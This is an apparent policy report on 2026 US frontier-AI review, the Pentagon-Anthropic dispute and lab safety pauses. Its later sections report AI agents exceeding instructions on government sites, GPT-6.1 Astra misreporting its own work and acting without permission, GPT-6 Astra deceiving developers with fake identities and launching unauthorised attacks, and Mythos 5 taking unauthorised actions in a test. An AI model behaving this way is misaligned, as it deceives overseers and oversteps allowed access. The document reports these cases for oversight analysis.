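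In the July card, OpenAI added that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models, and that it was "starting conservatively", accepting some disruption for harmless users. OpenAI may have tightened the safeguards during the preview because testers found gaps or because officials wanted it to. It may also have had them in place all along and only mentioned them later. As with Anthropic's new classifier, outsiders cannot tell how much of the caution is the company's own.

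The delay did little harm to the credibility of OpenAI's rating of the model, mainly because the company was open about the cause. It named the government as the reason on the day, published the rating alongside that explanation, and did not change the rating when the restriction ended. Outsiders therefore did not have to guess whether OpenAI privately thought the model too dangerous. The government's approval is harder to interpret because, without a published standard, outsiders cannot know whether officials found the safeguards adequate or just had no further objections.

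### The August framework

The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework for these reviews. An official told Axios that the framework was complete by the deadline, but *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that the White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

Officials previewed the framework for industry on 4 August. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies among the attendees. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the administration largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. Both accounts can be true if the administration invited only a few of these developers.

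Even the companies that attended the August meeting do not have a copy of the final security procedure. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September, the government had shared a draft and companies had sent back edits, but nobody at the meeting could scan or photograph the final text. The companies have since been relying largely on memory to follow it.

The public knows about the framework only through leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reports, citing people briefed on the meetings, that the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art". If the leaks are accurate, this wording gives officials more room to decide case by case than the executive order did, which tied coverage to a score on a cyber benchmark. Axios also could not establish who the "trusted partners"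 would be (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

The framework leaves out open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the text explicitly says it does not restrict such models after release. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, officials told companies that they were considering extending it to open-weight models. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen, and a voluntary scheme works only on companies that want Washington's favor. "China doesn't care about that," one source told Axios. The exclusion is understandable on practical grounds, but it means that officials do not review open models, which, unlike closed ones, cannot be withdrawn after release.

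A second gap concerns what models do before release. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic later disclosed three similar incidents of its own. The framework has no process for reporting such incidents publicly. The review may also start too late to prevent them, because it begins a month before trusted partners get a model, and a lab can run the model internally long before that.

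### Objections to the secrecy

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish "baffling" and wrote that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for its most important technology. Forlini could not determine whether the motive was national security or a wish to avoid outside comment. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons, though officials had told companies that they would hold a public event to promote the framework.

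*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that more than two dozen groups from left and right called for the framework's publication in September. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the groups argued that unaccountable governance of AI would probably reduce public trust. Withholding the framework also puts start-ups that never saw it at a commercial disadvantage, because a large lab that helped edit the draft can plan its next release around the rules. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for review, because they knew too little about it.

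Some secrecy about the tests is reasonable. If the questions leaked, developers could train on them and the scores would mean little. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, AI start-up founder Siméon Campos says labs might try to game the benchmarks. A detailed list of the attacks officials fear most would also help an adversary. But these risks do not justify hiding the deadlines, the choice of partners or the criteria for coverage. Tech Policy Press suggests a workable division in which the attack tests stay classified, while developers can use a public screen based on computing power or capability to see whether to expect a review.

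### From the framework to the autumn accord

The administration had still not published the framework on 13 October. That day, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents labs from sharing a model with foreign governments.

By then the White House had a second, more visible agreement with the industry. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after a meeting with Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a self-regulatory plan based on independent audits and internal controls. On 3 December, the chairs of Trump's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four of the commitment's goals, according to Semafor reporting cited in Political Wire's *Trump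 AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The group also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

The accord is not binding, and its deadlines do not apply to the August framework. It could still do more for credibility than a secret review, because an auditor who can publish would give outsiders a check on a lab's findings.

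Officials' use of the framework on actual releases is difficult to trace. The two best-documented reviews, of GPT-5.6 and Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber, took place before the framework existed. Google said on 21 July that it had shared Flash Cyber with the government before release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a month after officials completed the framework. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for hacking, so it would be an obvious candidate for review. But because the rules are secret, outsiders depend on the lab or an official to disclose whether a model was covered, how long the government had it and whether anyone asked for changes.

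### Voluntary review or licensing

Critics who agree on little else have concluded that the government now in effect licenses frontier models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (26 June 2026) calls the order "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and Thierer used nearly the same words in August. The Center for American Progress paper, also by Conner, makes the fullest argument. He accepts that no single step created a licence, but argues that the export controls on Anthropic, the request to OpenAI, the green light and the secret framework together did, because every lab had seen what could happen to a company that displeased the administration.

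The claim is easier to judge against the usual features of a licence.

| Feature of a licence | In the executive order | In practice, June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission before release | Expressly not authorised | OpenAI waited for a green light |
| Penalty for going ahead without it | None | None written down, but Commerce had just shut down Fable |
| A standard the applicant can read | Classified threshold, shared "as appropriate" | "Mythos-like" capability, then an unpublished framework |
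| A time limit | Up to 30 days before release to partners | 13 days between GPT-5.6's preview and its general release |
| A right of appeal | No enforceable rights | None publicly known |
| Coverage of all comparable products | Any developer may take part | Closed models only |

The administration can reply that OpenAI agreed to its request. The source who explained the request to Axios denied that the government was suddenly taking a heavier hand and said this was "what's happening with models of that caliber". This defense has some merit. The delay was short, and officials applied the same caution to OpenAI as they had to Anthropic, although OpenAI was not in a public fight with them. The similar treatment counts against a political motive for the GPT-5.6 request. Conner himself acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have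 done something similar.

A scheme is voluntary only if a company can decline, however, and OpenAI had little reason to think it could. The closest example of a refusal is one that officials attribute to Anthropic on 12 June, and Commerce shut down Anthropic's models that evening. The request to OpenAI therefore worked as a licence requirement for a closed US frontier model. The evidence on later models is weaker.

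The labs also lack the protections that come with a real licence. A licence applicant can normally read the standard and challenge a refusal in court. A company that has agreed to a request has no refusal to challenge, so the courts that would strike down compulsory licensing may never hear a case. Conner worries that a president could use such a system to favour a company in which his family had invested, or to give one political party's committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other, though he offers these as hypothetical abuses. They are troubling mainly because the public would have little chance of finding out.

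Sacks objected on different grounds. He had sided with the government against Anthropic, but after the GPT-5.6 request he wrote that Trump's strategy for winning the AI race was to be "pro-innovation" and warned, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, predicted that unexplained interventions would make companies "slow-walk new models". Axios reported that two security evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best US models in cybersecurity, and US officials could not ask Chinese developers to delay their releases.

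Thirteen days is a small loss in such a race, and uncertainty probably does more harm, because a company cannot plan around a hold it cannot predict. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". The Chinese results can support either side. If attackers can already get similar abilities elsewhere, keeping GPT-5.6 from the public protects less than officials hoped. But defenders then need strong models sooner, and a staged release gives some of them a head start.

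### Unexplained numbers from the NSA

The NSA has asked outsiders to accept unexplained security parameters before. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the internet, requires users to agree on a curve, an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b over a large finite set of numbers. Some curves are much easier to break than others. For a US standard adopted in 2000, the NSA supplied a seed number for each of several curves, and a public procedure turned the seed into the curve's constants. Outsiders could confirm that a curve came from its seed, but not how the NSA had obtained the seed. If the NSA had known of a secret weakness in one curve out of a million, it could have tried a few million seeds and submitted one that produced a weak curve.

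That possibility contributed to decades of suspicion about a backdoor. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator.

Suspicion of the NSA proved justified in the case of Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that became a US standard in 2006. It keeps a secret number s and uses two fixed points on a curve, P and Q. At each step it outputs most of the x-coordinate of the point sQ, and the x-coordinate of sP becomes the next secret. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the two points could know a number d such that P = dQ. That person could try the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing part of the output, recover sQ and multiply it by d to get sP. This reveals the next secret and therefore everything the generator will produce. In 2013, newspapers reported that the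 NSA had engineered the weakness, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The US standards institute withdrew the generator the following year.

For years, outsiders had similar grounds for suspecting both standards, because each contained unexplained numbers and the NSA was behind both. If the NSA had explained at the time how it made the seeds, outsiders would have had something to check. The NSA's director now determines which AI models count as covered, and the public can see even less. Shumow and Ferguson could demonstrate the danger in Dual_EC_DRBG because the algorithm was public. A researcher who suspects that officials drew the AI threshold to catch one company has nothing comparable to examine unless the government shares it.

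## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use

In February 2026, the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of its models in military contracts. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department declared the company a supply chain risk. Officials were pushing Anthropic towards less caution, the opposite of what they did in the June export-control case. In the same week, Anthropic dropped its safety framework's best-known promise, which was to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Outsiders had to work out whether that change was connected to the dispute.

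### Two limits in a military contract

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not the two uses in dispute.

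Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also built these limits into its models. But Lin found that the limits on the military version were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter or switch off a model after delivering it.

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary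 Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts.

### The deadline and the orders

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

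Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and told every agency to stop using its technology, giving some agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

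The formal designation followed on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

### What a supply-chain-risk designation is for

Congress created this power in 2010 because it feared hostile states or criminals might hide malicious code or counterfeit parts in military computer systems. The law defines the risk as the chance that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. The defense secretary may then exclude a supplier, even as a subcontractor, from contracts for sensitive national-security systems without the hearing a contractor would normally get.

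The Pentagon also invoked the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which applies across federal procurement, according to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures*. MeriTalk reported that the designation bars contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts.

Hegseth's post said contractors could not use Claude even in unrelated commercial work, a restriction that neither measure imposes. Government lawyers later conceded that this part of the post had no legal basis, but by then it had alarmed Anthropic's customers. More than 100 business customers contacted the company about the orders, and one partner switched to a competing model for a non-defence contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It made that forecast as a litigant, and a court blocked the measures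 before anyone could test it. Even if the forecast is several times too high, the threat to Anthropic's other business was far larger than the contract in dispute.

### Who decides what the military may do

The department's argument starts from democratic accountability, since Congress writes the laws of surveillance and war and an elected president commands the armed forces, whereas the head of a software company is unelected. The department argues that if a use is lawful, a commander should not have to consult a supplier's terms in the middle of an operation. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a vendor with such control creates "operational uncertainty" for the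 military.

Anthropic replied that it agreed the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that it had never objected to a particular operation. It claimed only the right to decide what it would sell, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. He also argued, in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), that Congress should set the limits because the technology was outpacing the law.

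The department is right that a company should not direct military operations, and a supplier already inside classified systems is hard to replace quickly during a war. But a refusal to sell is a veto only if nobody else can supply the product, and Hegseth himself said that others could. His argument justifies ending the contract, but not warning Anthropic's other customers away. In a comment to Axios reported by Scientific American, a senior official said, "We are going to make sure they pay a price", which suggests that the warning had another purpose.

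### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

| | District court, California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Measures challenged | Designation under the 2010 law, and Trump's and Hegseth's orders | Designation under the 2018 law |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the measures | 8 April: refused to block the designation |
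| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by 2–1 |
| Next step | Observers expected the government to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a chance to respond. In his original memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The government later dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic could tamper with a future version before delivering it. It also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The government's only remaining argument was its distrust of the company, which Michael's memo tied to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

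The department also followed poor procedure. Its rules require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. He finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The department told Congress that no milder measure would work, but did not say which ones it had considered.

The D.C. Circuit judges gave the department far more latitude. In April they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao both stressed how unpredictable AI models are, Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. In September Katsas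 wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not do work the contract allowed (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The majority has a point about the technology, because testing each new Claude model before use, as the department does, cannot rule out every hidden behaviour. But the same is true of every other lab's models, so this does not explain why the department excluded only Anthropic. Lin's account of the motive is more convincing because it rests on the officials' own words and the order in which they acted.

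The majority's reasoning could also discourage labs from being candid, because a lab that publicly names the uses it considers unsafe gives officials a reason to fear that it will train its models to refuse them. Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

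By December 2026, Anthropic had won one case and lost the other. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and off defence contracts, and a government lawyer had said the Pentagon would finish removing Claude by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business, and TechSpot's *Judge strikes down Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that civilian agencies were still using its models, including Fable and Mythos. The rehearing petition was pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

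### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the order against Anthropic. It said the agreement allowed all lawful purposes but ruled out mass domestic surveillance, and ruled out autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI would also run its own technical safeguards around the model.

On paper these limits resemble Anthropic's, but OpenAI's weapons limit depends on existing law and policy, and the department can rewrite its own policy. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even where the law allowed the use. In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei described OpenAI's "safety layer" as "safety theater". He had just lost the business to OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge, and OpenAI's safeguards might have given it a technical means of enforcing its terms, which Anthropic lacked.

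Some employees at Anthropic's competitors supported its position. Fortune reported that more than 100 Google employees asked their company for similar limits on military use of its Gemini models. Hegseth nevertheless got another leading lab to agree to military use for "all lawful purposes" without winning his argument with Anthropic. That agreement weakens the position of any lab that later wants to refuse such terms.

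### Usage limits and release thresholds

The disputed usage limits were separate from Anthropic's safety framework, although both sides called them a matter of AI safety. Usage limits in a contract restrict what a customer may do with a model the company has already released, whereas the framework's thresholds govern the release itself. None of those thresholds concerns surveillance or autonomous weapons, so Anthropic could have accepted all of Hegseth's terms without breaching its framework. Nobody at the Pentagon was asking it to release a model it had found too dangerous.

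The weapons limit resembles a threshold in one way, because it rests partly on a finding that Claude is not reliable enough to kill without human control. Anthropic held to that finding when changing it would have saved the company a great deal of money, which is good evidence that the company was sincere. The surveillance limit rests more on a view about what a democracy should permit, which test results could not settle.

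The refusal does not show, however, that Anthropic would hold to its release thresholds as firmly. Its leaders may care more about these two uses than about a framework rule they have come to think unwise, and they had abandoned such a rule shortly before the refusal.

### Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February, the day Amodei met Hegseth. The original 2023 policy set out the safeguards required at each level of capability. It said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the safeguards, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the commitment to pause covered deployment as well as development.

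Version 3.0 no longer contains that commitment. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* describes the replacement as a pause that applies only if Anthropic's leaders believe both that the company leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. If a rival is level with Anthropic, the company can keep training a model whose safeguards would have been inadequate under the old rule. In exchange, Anthropic promised regular Risk Reports and a published plan for improving its safeguards.

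Anthropic's main reason for narrowing its safety pledge was competition. It wrote that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe", because the least careful developers would set the pace. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) adds that Anthropic had hoped for an industry consensus on risks, but none formed. The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

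This is a reasonable argument about what one company can achieve alone. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company. The new condition is also hard to check because it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe about their rivals' progress.

Critics concentrated on the broken promise. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic had presented the commitment as unconditional, and that the policy could have said so if it had always depended on other companies doing the same. The blogger Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any lab's safety promises worthless. That last conclusion goes too far, because a promise may restrain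 a lab for years before the lab drops it, though the lab can still withdraw it just when keeping it would become a burden.

### Why the date mattered

The Pentagon dispute probably did not cause Anthropic to weaken its pause commitment. Hegseth wanted different contract terms, and weakening the commitment gave him nothing he had asked for. Two days after the change, Anthropic rejected his demand. The government may have influenced the change indirectly, since Anthropic cited the lack of regulation as a reason and this administration had done little to introduce any.

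Outsiders could not see Anthropic's deliberations, however, so for them the date of the change was evidence about its motives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab has a 5% chance in any given month of loosening its framework for its own reasons, and that a government ultimatum adds a separate 5% chance that it will do so to placate officials. If the lab loosens its framework in a month without an ultimatum, an outsider can assume it had its own reasons. If it does so in the month of an ultimatum, pressure is about as likely an explanation as the lab's own reasons. Even if the new text and the company's stated reasons were identical in both cases, the outsider would be right to trust them less in the second.

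Anthropic could do little afterwards to show that it had not given in to pressure, because a company that had given in would also deny it. A draft of version 3.0 published before Hegseth's January order would have been much better evidence. Anthropic could also have delayed the change until the dispute was over, but the lawsuits were still running in December, so it would have had to keep a rule it no longer believed in for most of the year.

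## Delays the labs announced themselves, autumn 2026

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October, because the model had done badly in safety tests. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Both companies gave safety reasons, and there is no public evidence that officials asked for either delay. But both were also trying to influence policy in Washington, and neither cited a published threshold for its decision, so these delays may not reveal more about the models than the government's holds did.

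### OpenAI's training pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On Friday 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that over the summer its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. Hours later it paused training of its latest models, for the second time in three months. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes two of the incidents. At the Department of Education, agents found developer keys for government data but collected only public information. In the other, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being told to. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

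The following Monday, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that she told the *Wall Street Journal* the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Both faults were more serious because the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without human help.

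OpenAI dropped this version but kept the underlying model. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that the company planned to build later versions on it while working on the faults. The next version OpenAI released was GPT-6.2, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) is dated 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement.

Neither fault is in the three areas that OpenAI's safety framework tracks. The faults could still matter under it, because a model that is good at hacking and ignores its instructions is harder to safeguard. But Jain attributed the decision to the model's results in alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people want, and outsiders cannot look up the "bar" the model missed.

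It is harder to guess where that bar was because of how GPT-6 Astra, the model already on the market, behaved in tests. On the same day, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. According to Jackson, Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and sent malicious code to open-source projects. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. Astra had attempted no attacks in OpenAI's own pre-release test, which had a different set-up.

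OpenAI may have required that a new model behave no worse than the last one. That would be a sensible rule and would explain why GPT-6.1 failed while GPT-6 stayed on sale, but outsiders can only infer that OpenAI applied it.

### Three delays at Anthropic

Amodei described several delays at Anthropic in one essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and news reports correctly described different ones. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported a delay in training, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in releases.

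The six-week pause applies to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. In a paragraph quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment.

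The other two delays concern models that Anthropic had already trained. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) wrongly describes the six weeks as a release delay but quotes the relevant passage. Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" because its classifiers against misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. The passage does not name the models.

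Amodei said that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the training delay. Anthropic's previous pause followed two incidents, in one of which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government cybersecurity test (Nolan, 2026), and the company was slower to disclose it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic was insisting that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. About two weeks later, the company revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. If a lab can pause without saying so, its silence is poor evidence that it has found nothing wrong.

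### Reasons and conditions

| Delay | Reason given | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause, 25 September | Agents had exceeded their instructions | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | More deception and unauthorised action than its predecessor | Nothing, since OpenAI moved on to later versions |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Security and alignment below the standard it wanted for the next generation | At least six weeks, then Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress in January |
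| Anthropic's release pause | Classifiers not good enough for more capable models | Better classifiers |
| Anthropic's limit on internal use | Further testing and stronger monitoring needed | No stated condition |

None of these reasons refers to a threshold in either company's framework, and where there is a condition, the company decides for itself whether it has met it. OpenAI gave somewhat better evidence, because Jain described two specific faults, whereas Amodei said only that Anthropic wanted a higher standard than it had. Neither company gave as much evidence as OpenAI had earlier for GPT-6 Astra, when it named the Critical threshold and published test results.

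The labs can reasonably argue that a framework is a minimum, and that a company that stopped only when a written rule required it would ignore any danger the rules didn't cover. Anthropic's framework explicitly lets it pause in such cases. But if a lab cites no standard when it delays a model, it doesn't have to meet one to resume. Anthropic could have given more specific conditions. When it moved staff to security work over the summer, each team had to meet set "exit criteria", according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). If it published similar criteria for the January decision, outsiders could judge whether it had kept to them.

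### Lobbying and commercial motives

OpenAI announced its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, who had said a few days earlier that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Withholding a model then could have helped OpenAI argue for a slowdown, or for leaving safety decisions to the companies. But OpenAI may also have made the announcement then because it would soon have had to explain the model's absence. The model was due in October, and the company's annual developer conference was on the same day as the White House meeting.

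Amodei himself connected Anthropic's actions with its lobbying. In his essay, he asks for federal power to block the training or release of models whose safeguards have not kept pace with their abilities, and presents Anthropic's own actions as a "demonstration of our belief in these principles". In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he acknowledged that Anthropic's advocacy of regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, meaning that it seeks rules that favour itself. A policy motive does not make the safety reason false, and a company that asked for such rules but ignored them would be less believable.

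OpenAI's decision was probably expensive. Jackson notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic and that investors had been reacting badly to news of safety problems. Both make it less likely that OpenAI was trying to create excitement about its products. The cost to Anthropic is less clear. Its shares rose about 7% after the announcement, which came less than two weeks after a stock market debut that had raised $81 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

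A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders cannot rule this out without seeing how Anthropic uses its computers. Another commenter thought someone would blow the whistle on a fake pause, and a third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers from building models to safety work. According to Nolan, it had already moved dozens of technical staff and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. These reassignments are a better sign of sincerity than the delay, because those people can no longer work on making the next model more capable.

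In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) is unconvinced by Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often given up money or its lead for its mission. He thinks the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not, and that at other times outside forces leave it little choice "in ways that are not obvious".

Government pressure could be one such force. On the weekend before the essay, rumours circulated that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, confirmed that each lab had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models, and that they had told the US government first. No public evidence connects these discoveries to the training delay. Amodei's denial could be true even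 if the discoveries influenced him, because a discovery is not an incident. But officials had good reason to talk to Anthropic about its unreleased models that autumn, and outsiders do not know what they said. When officials had earlier asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, it openly named the government as the cause, which counts slightly in the labs' favour.

### The antitrust suit

Competitors might also have agreed to slow down together. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did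 not need to wait for a waiver.

The subscribers sued before either company announced its autumn delay. The delays do not look coordinated, since they came nine weeks apart and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in between. Public statements can still encourage delays without any secret agreement, because a company that expects its rivals to slow down loses less by slowing down too.

Delaying a release in response to another lab's delay may be good for safety, but it makes the delay harder to interpret. If Anthropic waits partly because OpenAI has waited, its delay is weaker evidence of how worried it is about its own model. The suit also gives every lab a legal reason to describe its delays as independent decisions, whether or not they are.

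### METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report

Outsiders with access can test a lab's reasoning more directly. On 20 October, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

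METR therefore accepted Anthropic's finding but not all of the support for it. The difference matters for the next model because limited ability is only a temporary protection while Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable. METR's assessment independently supports the reason Amodei gave six weeks later, that the next generation would need better alignment and security, but it does not show that six weeks is long enough.

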